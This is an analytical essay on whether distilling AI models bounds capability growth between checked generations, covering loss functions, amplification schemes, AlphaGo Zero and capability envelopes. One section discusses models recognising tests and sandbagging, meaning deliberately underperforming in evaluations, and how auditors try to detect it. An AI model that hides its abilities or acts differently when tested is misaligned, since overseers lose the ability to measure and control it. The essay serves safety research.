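# Distillation as a bounded capability step toward aligned AI successors

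## Distillation and the argument that it makes a safe step

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers have mostly used it for compression, where the teacher is a large model that is expensive to run and the student is a small one that can replace it in daily use at a fraction of the cost.

Some AI safety researchers have another use for distillation. They expect people to reach very capable AI through successive generations of models, each helping to build and test the next. The danger is that one generation turns out far more capable than anyone had prepared for. A developer could try to rule this out by training each new model only on the outputs of a checked teacher, a model whose capabilities and conduct people have tested and judged acceptable. The student would then have no source of abilities that the teacher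 lacks. Distillation is supposed to make the change in capability from one checked generation to the next a bounded step, meaning that the developer knows its upper limit before training the student.

### Language models and what they learn from

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target.

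In ordinary pretraining the target is text that already exists, much of it from the web. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, give the loss for a text of $T$ tokens as

$$L_{\text{LM}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the token $x_t$ that actually came next and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on the token that the writer happened to use.

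Distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher instead of a human writer. The teacher can be a single model or a larger system built from models, such as one model that works on a problem for hours, many copies that divide the work, or a model combined with a search program. Much of the safety argument depends on which of these the developer uses.

### Three forms of distillation

The classical form matches probabilities. For each stretch of text, the teacher computes its full list of next-token probabilities $q$, and training pulls the student's list $p$ towards it. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

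$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{a} q(a)\,\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens $a$. It is zero when the two lists agree exactly and positive otherwise. The student learns more from such a list than from a single token, because the list also contains the teacher's relative preferences among the alternatives.

A made-up example shows why people expect the teacher's ability to limit the student's. Suppose that for some question the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and two wrong answers 0.2 and 0.1. An exact copy of the teacher has a KL loss of zero, and a student with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of about 0.085. A student that has become better than the teacher, with 0.98 on the right answer and 0.01 on each wrong one, has a loss of about 0.59, about seven times that of the weaker student. Further training would push this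 better student back down to the teacher's level of error.

Often a developer has only the teacher's text, without the probabilities behind it. The teacher then writes responses, and the student trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss, as if they were web text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call this sequence-level distillation. Its relation to the classical form follows from an identity that they also give. If the responses are fair samples from the teacher, the average loss is

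$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[-\log p(a)\right] = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

and $H(q)$, the entropy of the teacher's list, does not depend on the student. With enough samples the two forms therefore have the same target. With few samples the student gets a rough picture of it, and a developer who throws some of the samples away, keeping the correct ones for instance, has changed the target.

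In both forms, the student trains on text that the teacher or somebody else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. One mistake puts it in a position that its training data never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning: if the student has a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's own positions, its total error over $T$ decisions can grow in proportion to $\epsilon T^2$, so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the total error.

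On-policy distillation addresses this by grading the student's own work. The student writes a response $y$, and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token at that point. The objective, which *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contains in its standard form, is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

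Unlike the classical loss, this one is computed on text the student generates, and it measures the divergence in the opposite direction ("reverse KL"), which heavily penalizes the student for placing probability on tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Under reverse KL, a student too small to copy everything tends to settle on one of the teacher's ways of answering, instead of spreading its probability over all of them as it would under the classical loss.

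In practice the student receives a reward of $\log(q/p)$ for each token, where $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p$ is the student's. If the teacher's probability is 0.6 and the student's is 0.3, the reward is positive and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are swapped, training makes it less likely. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that this is a policy gradient, the standard update rule of reinforcement learning, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the whole method as reinforcement learning with a reward derived from the teacher. The ceiling remains, because an exact copy of the teacher still gets the best possible score. Averaged over the student's choices at a given position, the reward equals minus the reverse KL divergence, which is never above zero and reaches zero only when the student's probabilities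 equal the teacher's.

Song and Zheng warn that in on-policy distillation, a capable teacher can mislead the student when it has to continue from the student's mistake. People will usually have tested the teacher on its own responses, so good test results may be weaker evidence of how well it guides a student whose response has already gone wrong.

All of this concerns pure distillation, and much actual distillation is mixed. Lu and Liu train with

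$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{KD}},$$

where $L_{\text{KD}}$ is the KL loss against the teacher and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. One of their teachers had 0.7 billion parameters and averaged 37.8% on 15 benchmarks. A student architecture of 1.7 billion parameters averaged 40.1% with no teacher at all, and its scores improved by a further 1.3% in relative terms when that weaker teacher was added to the mix. So the student finished above its teacher. There is no mystery in this, since the best weight was $\alpha = 0.2$ and four fifths of the loss concerned ordinary text that the teacher had no part in. But it means that the word "distillation" in a description of a training run guarantees nothing about a ceiling. The safety argument needs $\alpha = 1$, and Lu and Liu generally found pure distillation worse than a mixture, so a developer who wants the ceiling probably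 has to give up some performance for it.

### Training on outcomes

The natural comparison is with reinforcement learning on outcomes. A model attempts a task, an automatic test or a judge scores the result, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The objective is to maximise

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[R(y)\right],$$

where $R(y)$ might be 1 if a computer program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The formula contains no teacher. In the made-up case above, the student with 0.98 on the right answer now scores 0.98 and an exact copy of the teacher scores 0.7, so training moves in the opposite direction from distillation. Nothing in the objective marks the level of any demonstrator, and the model improves for as long as it can find behaviour that scores better.

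*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself. The researchers also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in records of human games. When tested on professional games, the imitator picked the human's move in 54.3% of positions and the self-taught network in 49.0%. The self-taught player still beat the imitator within its first 24 hours of training. Imitation training would have penalised it for matching the experts less often, even though it played better.

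For Go this has no downside, because winning is exactly what the programmers wanted. In other tasks the score is usually only a proxy for what people want. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which summarises a plan by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a trade-off between training an agent on distant consequences and training it to imitate people. Training on distant consequences can discover new and powerful strategies, but optimising even a nearly correct proxy may be disastrous. Imitation keeps the agent within the range of known human behaviour, which in her account reduces the risk without removing it, but severely limits what the agent can do.

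### Plans that proceed by generations

Christiano's plan is an attempt to keep the safety of imitation without its limit. Cotra's example is a personal assistant. A human, H, trains a first model to do the job as H would. The model is no cleverer than H, but it is fast and H can run many copies. H puts one copy to work on the meeting schedule, another on lunch and another on the household budget, and combines the results. The system of H and the copies makes better decisions than H alone, and it is slow and expensive. A second model then learns to reproduce that system's results quickly, H gets copies of the second model to work with, and the cycle starts again. In pseudocode, lightly adapted from Cotra's:

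```
A ← an untrained model
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

The critique *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the recursion as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the human and A[n] is the current model. `Amplify` stands for the human working with many copies of the model, and `Distil` for training a fast model on what that team produces. On the first pass A is useless and H can ignore it, so the first trained model imitates H. The same human takes part in every round.

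A reader commenting on Cotra's summary calculated how fast this grows, assuming that each team consists of one human and two copies of the latest model and that every imitation is perfect. The first model stands in for one person, the second for a team of three, the third for seven, and the model after $n$ rounds for $2^n - 1$ people, or 1,023 after ten rounds. The commenter thought the plan safe if each model imitates the team, and unsafe if the team instead gives rewards for the model to maximise. Cotra's outline allows either method, provided the rewards are dense and narrow judgements of individual actions.

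The plan was never a finished design. Cotra lists conditions it seems to need: distillation must preserve alignment (roughly, the model's pursuit of what its users want), amplification must preserve it too, and at least some people must be able to reach arbitrarily high capability by delegating to assistants like themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such schemes, complained in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he could find no concrete setup that gave all the free variables consistent values at once. His complaint is a reason to specify, before judging the argument, which system is the teacher, what the student trains on, and what people have checked.

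More recent plans give the models a larger role. Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has outlined an iterated hand-off in which human developers build a system M_1 and, once they are satisfied that it is fit for the job, have it build a more capable system M_2. M_2 then builds its own successor. Clymer would hand over only if M_1 surpasses the people it replaces in every skill the job requires and is also more trustworthy than they are, meaning that it will continue to behave about as safely as it did in tests. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to verify than skill. He justifies the later hand-offs by induction, arguing that a system that maintains safety as well as human overseers would at one stage can do the same at the next.

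Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends deferring first to AI systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, arguing that less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming (hiding their own aims from the people who test them). These first systems would work on aligning their successors and on whether to build more capable ones at all.

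A hand-off does not by itself limit how far M_2 may exceed M_1. Distillation might provide that limit, if M_1 is a checked teacher and M_2 trains only on its outputs. Combining distillation with reinforcement learning weakens the limit. One suggestion in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* is to train a model to imitate humans or a weaker model that is not scheming, then apply a small amount of reinforcement learning. This may well help against scheming, but reinforcement learning does not itself limit capability, so any bound on the result has to come from keeping that stage small.

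### The argument in five premises

The full case for distillation as a safe step has five premises. It uses the term "capability envelope" for the set of tasks that a model can do at a stated reliability, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts.

1. **The check is right about the teacher.** The tests have found what the teacher can do and how it behaves, including abilities it does not show unprompted and conduct it might reserve for occasions when nobody is testing.
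2. **The student stays within the teacher's capability envelope.** Training on the teacher's outputs gives the student no ability, at the stated reliability, that the teacher lacks.
3. **The student keeps the teacher's conduct.** If the teacher is honest, follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests, so does the student.
4. **A smaller step is easier to check.** People, or the previous generation of models, can examine a slightly more capable student more reliably than a much more capable one.
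5. **Safe steps add up to a safe chain.** If every step passes its check, the last model in the chain is acceptable too, however far it is from the first.

The premises can fail separately. A student could be no more capable than its teacher and still behave worse, since lying or ignoring an instruction takes no great ability, or it could behave like its teacher but be more capable than expected. The loss functions above are directly relevant only to the second and third premises, and even there they describe the result of perfect training, in which the student matches the teacher everywhere. Real students match imperfectly, and the loss function alone doesn't determine whether they are worse, better, or merely different where they diverge from the teacher. The fourth and fifth premises are disputed, and any plan that relies on small steps between generations would need them, whether or not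 it used distillation.

### Where the growth comes from

Together, these premises seem to rule out the purpose of a chain of generations, which is to reach more capable systems. If no student exceeds its teacher, then a model M can only produce a successor that is at most as capable as itself. The same limit applies to each successor, so no later generation can be more capable than M.

The growth comes from amplification, which means getting better answers out of a model by running it longer, in many copies, or with search and tools. Write Amp(M) for the amplified system. Its answers are better than M's and cost more to produce. If the developer uses Amp(M) as the teacher, the student M′ can improve on M without exceeding its teacher, and it should land somewhere in the interval

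$$M \;\le\; M' \;\le\; \text{Amp}(M).$$

Ranking models on a single scale like this is a simplification, because one may be better at chemistry and another at law, but it is enough to show how the argument works.

The upper bound is the safety claim, and it assumes that students stay within the teacher's range of capabilities. The lower bound is only a hope that distillation will be worthwhile. That hope is reasonable if M′ starts as a copy of M and trains on better answers than M gives, but the student can still disappoint, which wastes money but is seldom dangerous. Song and Zheng report that a larger teacher sometimes produces a weaker student when the two are far apart, and that the best teacher for a given student depends on how much training the student gets.

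The check must therefore cover Amp(M), because tests of M alone measure only the lower end of the interval. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hard problems in one attempt, and 60% when fifty copies work together and compare results. Its student might solve 35% or 58%, and a developer who had tested only the single model would have no grounds for predicting one over the other. The 60% figure bounds the step, but measuring it takes fifty times as much compute. Conduct must also be tested at the group level, because the student imitates what the group produces, and copies that behave well on their own may not behave well together. For this reason, Cotra lists the preservation of alignment under amplification as a separate condition.

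In exchange, the developer gets a way to limit the size of the capability step. If the argument holds, the step can be no larger than the gap between M and Amp(M), which the developer can shrink by using fewer copies or less time. Outcome-based reinforcement learning has no exact equivalent. The developer can stop training early, but can find out how large the step was only by testing the result.

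The control works only if Amp(M) includes everything that went into the teacher's outputs. Song and Zheng describe on-policy self-distillation, a family of methods in which the teacher is the student model given extra material, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. This is a kind of amplification. But if the worked solution came from a human expert or a stronger model, the upper end of the interval moves to that source's level of capability, and checking the original model with its usual tools would not reveal this.

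### AlphaGo Zero as a worked example

Cotra presents Christiano's scheme as a generalisation of AlphaGo Zero, and Go is one of the few places where somebody has published strengths for both ends of such an interval. The program has two parts. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win. A tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, and generally ends up with much stronger move probabilities, $\pi$, than the network's own, $p$. The network is M, and the network with search is Amp(M). Training makes the network predict both the search's choices and the eventual winner $z$, with the loss

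$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The middle term is the probability-matching loss of classical distillation, with the search as teacher. The last term keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. The improved network then goes back into the search, which gets stronger, and the games it produces become the next round's training data. Silver and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on Atari games, where researchers trained a network on the output of a fixed search and never put the network back into it, so there was only one distillation step rather than a chain of them.

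After 40 days of training and 29 million games, Silver and colleagues rated the finished program on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The network alone, playing its highest-probability move, rated 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the same network rated 5,185. If every 200 points multiply the odds by three, the 2,130-point gap makes the searching version a favourite by more than 100,000 to one. Those odds are too extreme to confirm by playing games, but the difference is clearly large.

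So the student stayed far below its teacher, even after 40 days of learning to predict the search. These ratings do not support Cotra's summary that the distilled network performs comparably to the search it imitates. The gap is mildly encouraging for the safety argument, which treats the teacher's capability as an upper limit on the student's. It also shows that testing only the network would miss how strong it is with search. The network alone rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 program that beat the European champion. With search, the same network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60 to 0.

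The example has limits. Silver and colleagues rate the bare network only at the end of training, so the figures show one interval rather than the sequence of steps that led there. There were many steps, since the program generated its games in about 1,160 batches of 25,000. The training also wasn't pure distillation. The rules of Go determine the winner $z$ of every finished game without error, and this signal also steers the search through the value estimate. A group of language-model copies debating a question of policy has no such error-free signal, so the claim that its answers are better than a single copy's needs separate evidence.

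AlphaGo Zero's training included a check between generations. Each new network, using search, played 400 games against the current best and replaced it as the source of training data only if it won more than 55% of them. This tested for progress but set no upper limit on the size of the improvement. A developer who wanted bounded steps could run the same match and also reject a network that won by too much.

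Even the upper end of the interval depends on how much time the program gets to search. The program earned its rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move, but it learned from games played at about 0.4 seconds per move, so its teacher was weaker than the system with the published rating. A developer could strengthen the teacher at any time by allowing more. Once the network improved, the same 0.4 seconds of search also produced better play, so the limit on a new model playing alone never applied to that model with its own search. "Amp(M)" therefore refers to a different system for every budget of time, copies and tools, and a check at one budget doesn't establish what the system can do with a larger one.

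## What a teacher's capability envelope is and how it is measured

The capability envelope makes the budget behind a capability claim explicit. For a model $M$ with a set of tools $u$, write

$$E(M;\, r, k, u) = \{\, t : \Pr(\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts at task } t \text{ succeeds}) \ge r \,\},$$

where $r$ is the reliability that the developer asks for and $k$ is the number of attempts. Suppose a model repairs a certain software fault in 60% of its attempts when it can run the code, and in 20% when it can only read it. With the code runner and a single attempt, the task is inside the envelope at a reliability of 50% and outside it at 90%. Three attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 94%, which brings the task inside at 90% too. With one attempt and no code runner, it is outside at both levels.

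The second premise, that the student stays within the teacher's range, then becomes $E(S) \subseteq E(T)$, where $S$ is the student and $T$ the teacher. This claim has no definite meaning until $r$, $k$ and $u$ are specified for each model, and their values may differ between the two.

### Why an average cannot stand for the envelope

Developers mostly report capability as an average score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test tasks. On a benchmark with fifty chemistry tasks and fifty law tasks, one model might solve all the chemistry tasks and none of the law tasks, while another does the reverse. Both would score 50%. If the first model is the checked teacher and the second is its student, the capability step measured by average score is zero, even though every task the student solves is outside the teacher's envelope.

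Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, finds this mistake in how researchers evaluate distillation. They report that the student's score is close to the teacher's and treat this as evidence that the student has kept the teacher's other capabilities. Wang is concerned with lost capabilities, and the evidence includes a test method for distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores had missed. For the safety argument, the concern is capabilities the student gains, because a student can score below its teacher on average and still do something the teacher cannot.

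A small rise in a composite score, which combines results from several tests, can include much larger changes in individual capabilities. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which describes the new model and its safety tests, lists the model at 56 on the composite Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and its predecessor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 52. Between the two models, the success rate on Terminal-bench 3.0, a test of general agent capabilities, rose from 5.4% to 14.9%. The score on a benchmark of long software engineering tasks rose from 48.6% to 65.3%, while the score on a chart-reading benchmark fell from 85.2% to 84.5%. A developer who had promised to keep every step below five index points would have kept that promise even though the success rate on the agent test nearly tripled.

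The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such uneven capabilities as jagged. It adds that performance depends heavily on the test examples and prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a given dangerous task. This makes a bounded step hard to verify, because setting an upper limit on a student's capabilities means claiming that it cannot do anything beyond that limit.

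### One attempt or sixty-four

The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds has the name pass@k. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ per attempt, and each attempt starts afresh, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A teacher that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%. Its pass@10 is about 40%, and its pass@64 is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%.

Suppose a student of this teacher succeeds on every first attempt. At a required reliability of 90%, the task is far outside the teacher's pass@1 envelope but inside its pass@64 envelope. A developer who tested the teacher with single attempts will see a leap from 5% to 100%, while one who allowed 64 attempts will see a task that was already within the teacher's reach. Both measurements are correct, so "the student stayed within its teacher's envelope" can be true at one setting and false at another. The relevant setting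 depends on how the developer makes the training data. If the student trains on one unselected answer per task and copies the teacher perfectly, it also succeeds 5% of the time. If the developer draws many answers per task and trains the student only on the successful ones, the student's pass@1 can rise to the teacher's pass@k.

Even when the wider envelope is the right one for the bound, it doesn't show how much less reliable the teacher is than the student on long jobs. In a job made of ten such tasks in a row, all of which must succeed, the teacher's chance with one attempt at each is $0.05^{10}$, about one in ten trillion, while the student finishes every time. If an automatic test checks each attempt and the teacher may try each task up to 64 times, its chance rises to about 68%. Without such a test, nothing identifies which of the teacher's 64 answers to build on. So a developer who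 finds the short task inside the pass@64 envelope still has to measure the long job separately.

A teacher's average pass@1 score doesn't show how much more it could solve with repeated attempts. A teacher could average 5% on two benchmarks in different ways. On the first, each attempt at any task has a 5% chance of success, while on the second, the teacher always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest. With 64 attempts per task, the expected share of tasks solved at least once rises to 96% on the first benchmark but stays at 5% on the second. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to sample each task many times. For students that imitate reasoning models, Wang recommends collecting several samples of the teacher's behaviour and testing on problems near the limit of the teacher's ability.

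Measuring the envelope takes many samples. If a teacher succeeds at a task on 5% of attempts, a tester who gives it 20 attempts will see no success about 36% of the time, and may conclude that the task is beyond it. Being 95% confident that a task lies outside the pass@64 envelope, at a reliability of 50%, takes about 280 attempts without a success. A safety check has to cover many tasks, each needing its own attempts.

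### What the bound has to refer to

A teacher's capability can mean three different things: what it showed in its tests, what it can do under strong elicitation, or what it could do after further training. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". Better prompts, more computing time, tools and some additional training all count as elicitation.

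The bounding argument depends on the teacher's capability envelope under strong elicitation. Test results are evidence about that envelope, but if the tests were weak, the student can exceed the teacher's results without exceeding its capabilities. The envelope doesn't need to include what the teacher might learn from further training, since the teacher can't demonstrate a skill in its outputs before acquiring it. Likewise, the bound covers the student only as it comes out of distillation, so anyone who trains it further needs a new argument.

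The elicitation has to be at least as strong as the conditions under which the teacher writes the training data, because the check has to cover the amplified system and not just the bare model. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to match both the elicitation abilities of likely misusers and the tools and software around the model in its expected use. For a teacher, expected use ought to include writing training data.

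### How a check can understate the teacher

The simplest cause is weak elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe how the capability was elicited applies only to the configuration tested. It cites a 2024 result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made a much larger difference than changing the model version on certain agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps. If that holds more widely, the uncertainty in measuring one teacher could exceed the step the developer is trying to bound.

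Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will test for and handle dangerous capabilities, do not always show that their elicitation methods are adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50% for its justification of elicitation. The framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning (additional training on a small set of examples) and tool use, but gave no empirical evidence that these were enough to match a determined attacker. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

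Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly recognises a testing environment but cannot bypass its restrictions. Anthropic's analysis, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use even when it does not say so. Recognising a test doesn't in itself lower a score, but it would matter if the model also tended to perform differently in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions hints that the model was aware of evaluation and grading, though this awareness seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly.

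Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests, is the hardest case. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Prompting did not reliably reveal the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. One example can hardly teach a difficult skill from scratch, so the models presumably already had it.

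The same training sometimes improved honest models too, which makes it a poor detector of sandbagging. This matters less for the bounding argument, because the developer wants the teacher's highest attainable score, whatever the reason for the earlier, lower one. A more serious limit is that the models in this exercise were trained to underperform, as a proxy for models that hide their abilities for their own reasons. Such models might respond differently to training, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* calls for further research on whether the technique will keep working.

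*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines a way to detect sandbagging from answers alone, borrowed from clinical neuropsychology. Guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right, so somebody who gets only 5% right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. Small language models instructed to underperform did not show this pattern. They favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the correct answers. Larger models may behave differently, but a score near chance does not prove ignorance.

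If tests understate the teacher's capabilities, the argument can fail even when its second premise holds and the student stays within the teacher's actual capabilities. Suppose a developer will accept a model that can do at most 30% of some set of dangerous tasks. Tests show the teacher doing 20%, but it can actually do 50%. A student that can do 45% is less capable than its teacher but well over the limit. If the student's tests are as weak as the teacher's, the developer may never notice.

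Whether the hidden ability reaches the student depends on when the teacher holds back. A teacher that underperforms in tests but works normally when it writes training data passes on more than its test results showed. If it holds back in both settings, a student that starts without the ability has no demonstration of it to copy. Grading the training outputs as well as the test answers is therefore a sensible precaution, because the developer already has those outputs and the student will imitate them. This check covers only the tasks that appear in the data, so it can't replace the tests.

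Checks can also overstate a teacher's capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many models may have trained on the questions in their benchmarks, which inflates their scores. If memorisation raises a teacher's score from a true 60% to a measured 80%, a student with a true score of 75% appears to be safely below the teacher when it is actually 15 points above.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case that tries to avoid depending on capability measurements. If a model can deliberately underperform, every statement about its capability has an error that nobody can measure, so the case relies on safeguards that work at any level of capability, such as inspecting the code the model writes. Distillation as a bounded step can't avoid that dependence, because its bound is a measured capability.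 A developer can add the same safeguards, but the part of the argument that the measurement can't support then depends on those safeguards rather than on the bound.

### Developers who rely on a stronger sibling's tests

Developers already use a related argument when they release a model that is less capable than one they have tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) makes the argument most plainly. The company had tested the larger Gemini 3 Pro for critical capability levels, which its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro reached none of them. Because Gemini 3 Flash "is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", the company relied on the larger model's results and concluded that Flash was unlikely to reach any either.

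Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) again relies on a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no longer describes the smaller one as less capable. It claims only that Gemini 3.5 Flash has no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" with respect to frontier safety. The older wording would not have fit the card's results, because Gemini 3.5 Flash leads on ten of the 13 measures with scores for both models, including a test of financial analysis where it scores 57.9% to the larger model's 43.0%. It trails on abstract puzzles, difficult academic questions and one test of long documents, so neither model's envelope is likely to contain the other's. Google DeepMind ran additional cybersecurity tests because earlier models in the series had reached an alert threshold in that domain, and found the new model still below the critical level. For the other domains, the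 card gives its conclusion without the supporting figures.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) uses almost the same wording for a smaller model, also based on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company then tested Gemini 3.7 Flash in full, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on those results, so the reference model is the predecessor rather than a stronger sibling. The card again claims no material increase in the safety domains, while Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* advertises "substantial gains" over the predecessor, including in software engineering. Both claims can be true, but cybersecurity is one of the safety domains and draws on many of the same skills as software engineering, so a reader would want to see the comparison.

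Anthropic tests each new model and then compares the results with those of a stronger one. It judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and that the risk of catastrophe remained low with current mitigations. Its policy requires a published risk analysis when a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a similar comparison with stronger models, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which had already been assessed. Even when a model is less capable than an earlier one, Anthropic assesses its conduct separately, and for Opus 4.8 it also considered additional risks from general release. It judged that Sonnet 5 posed very low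 alignment risk, but more than earlier Sonnet models had.

A lower price is another reason a weaker sibling may not be covered. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts that a model of roughly Mythos-level ability also falls short of the thresholds Mythos did not pass, provided somebody has confirmed that half the price and a somewhat higher speed make no difference. The pass@k formula shows why price should be checked. If two models each succeed in 5% of attempts, a budget that buys 32 attempts from the more expensive one gives an 81% chance of at least one success. The same budget buys 64 attempts at half the price, which raises the chance to 96%.

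The EU code turns the inference into a rule. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and skip independent external evaluation, if the model's scores on light-weight benchmarks are all at or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, know of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk, and leave a safety margin for measurement error. Applying the limit to every score is much better than comparing averages, though light-weight benchmarks still sample only a few points of an envelope. Gemini 3.5 Flash would probably fail the benchmark condition against Gemini 3.1 Pro if the benchmarks in its card were the relevant ones. The code lets signatories disregard minor gains that don't materially increase risk, but a fifteen-point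 gain on a benchmark is probably too large to count as minor.

General rank is an especially poor guide to what specialised models can do. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, the Cyber version produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser as the best commercial models, which are much larger. Google is reporting on its own product, but cybersecurity is one of the domains where safety tests matter most.

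The reasoning in these Google cards does not depend on how the smaller model learned. Gemini 3 Flash is "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, but its card does not say that it trained only on the larger model's outputs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is based on an earlier Flash-Lite, not on the model whose tests its card relies on. Google compares finished models, so it learns where the new one stands only after training it, whereas a bounded step would require knowing the upper limit beforehand.

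## When imitation keeps the student within the teacher's range

The second premise, that distillation gives the student no ability the teacher lacks, is at its strongest when the imitation is perfect. Let $P_T(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher answers the prompt $x$ with the response $y$, and let $P_S(y \mid x)$ be the student's. A perfect imitator satisfies

$$P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } y.$$

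When a student imitates its teacher perfectly, no test that looks only at responses can tell the two models apart. If the teacher repairs a certain software fault in 20% of its attempts, so does the student, and their pass@64 scores also match. Given the same tools, they issue the same commands equally often. Their capability envelopes are therefore the same at every setting. This holds even for dangerous tasks the developer didn't think of beforehand, and the developer doesn't need to understand how the student works inside. The same reasoning applies to conduct, so if the teacher never lies, the student doesn't either.

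Training only lowers the student's average divergence from the teacher over the prompts in the training data, and a small divergence remains.

### What a small divergence allows

The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any event:

$$\text{TV}(P_S, P_T) = \max_A \, |P_S(A) - P_T(A)|.$$

An event $A$ here is any set of responses, such as all those in which the code passes its tests. Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on this distance:

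$$\text{TV}(P_S, P_T) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

The bound holds for either direction of the divergence and is useful for ordinary capability measurements. If the divergence is 0.02 nats per response (nats are the unit when the logarithm is natural), the bound is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. If the teacher passes a test half the time, the student then passes it at most about 60% of the time. On any score between 0 and 1, their averages differ by at most 0.1.

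For rare events it is nearly empty. If the teacher does something once in a million responses, a limit of 0.1 above that rate excludes very little. The divergence itself gives a sharper limit than Pinsker's inequality here. Sorting all responses into two groups, those inside the event and those outside, cannot increase the divergence, so a teacher with rate $t$ and a student with rate $s$ must satisfy

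$$t \log\frac{t}{s} + (1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-s} \le 0.02$$

in the classical direction, and the same inequality with $s$ and $t$ exchanged under reverse KL. Solving for $s$ gives the highest rates that a divergence of 0.02 nats allows.

| Teacher's rate | Student's highest rate, classical KL | Student's highest rate, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
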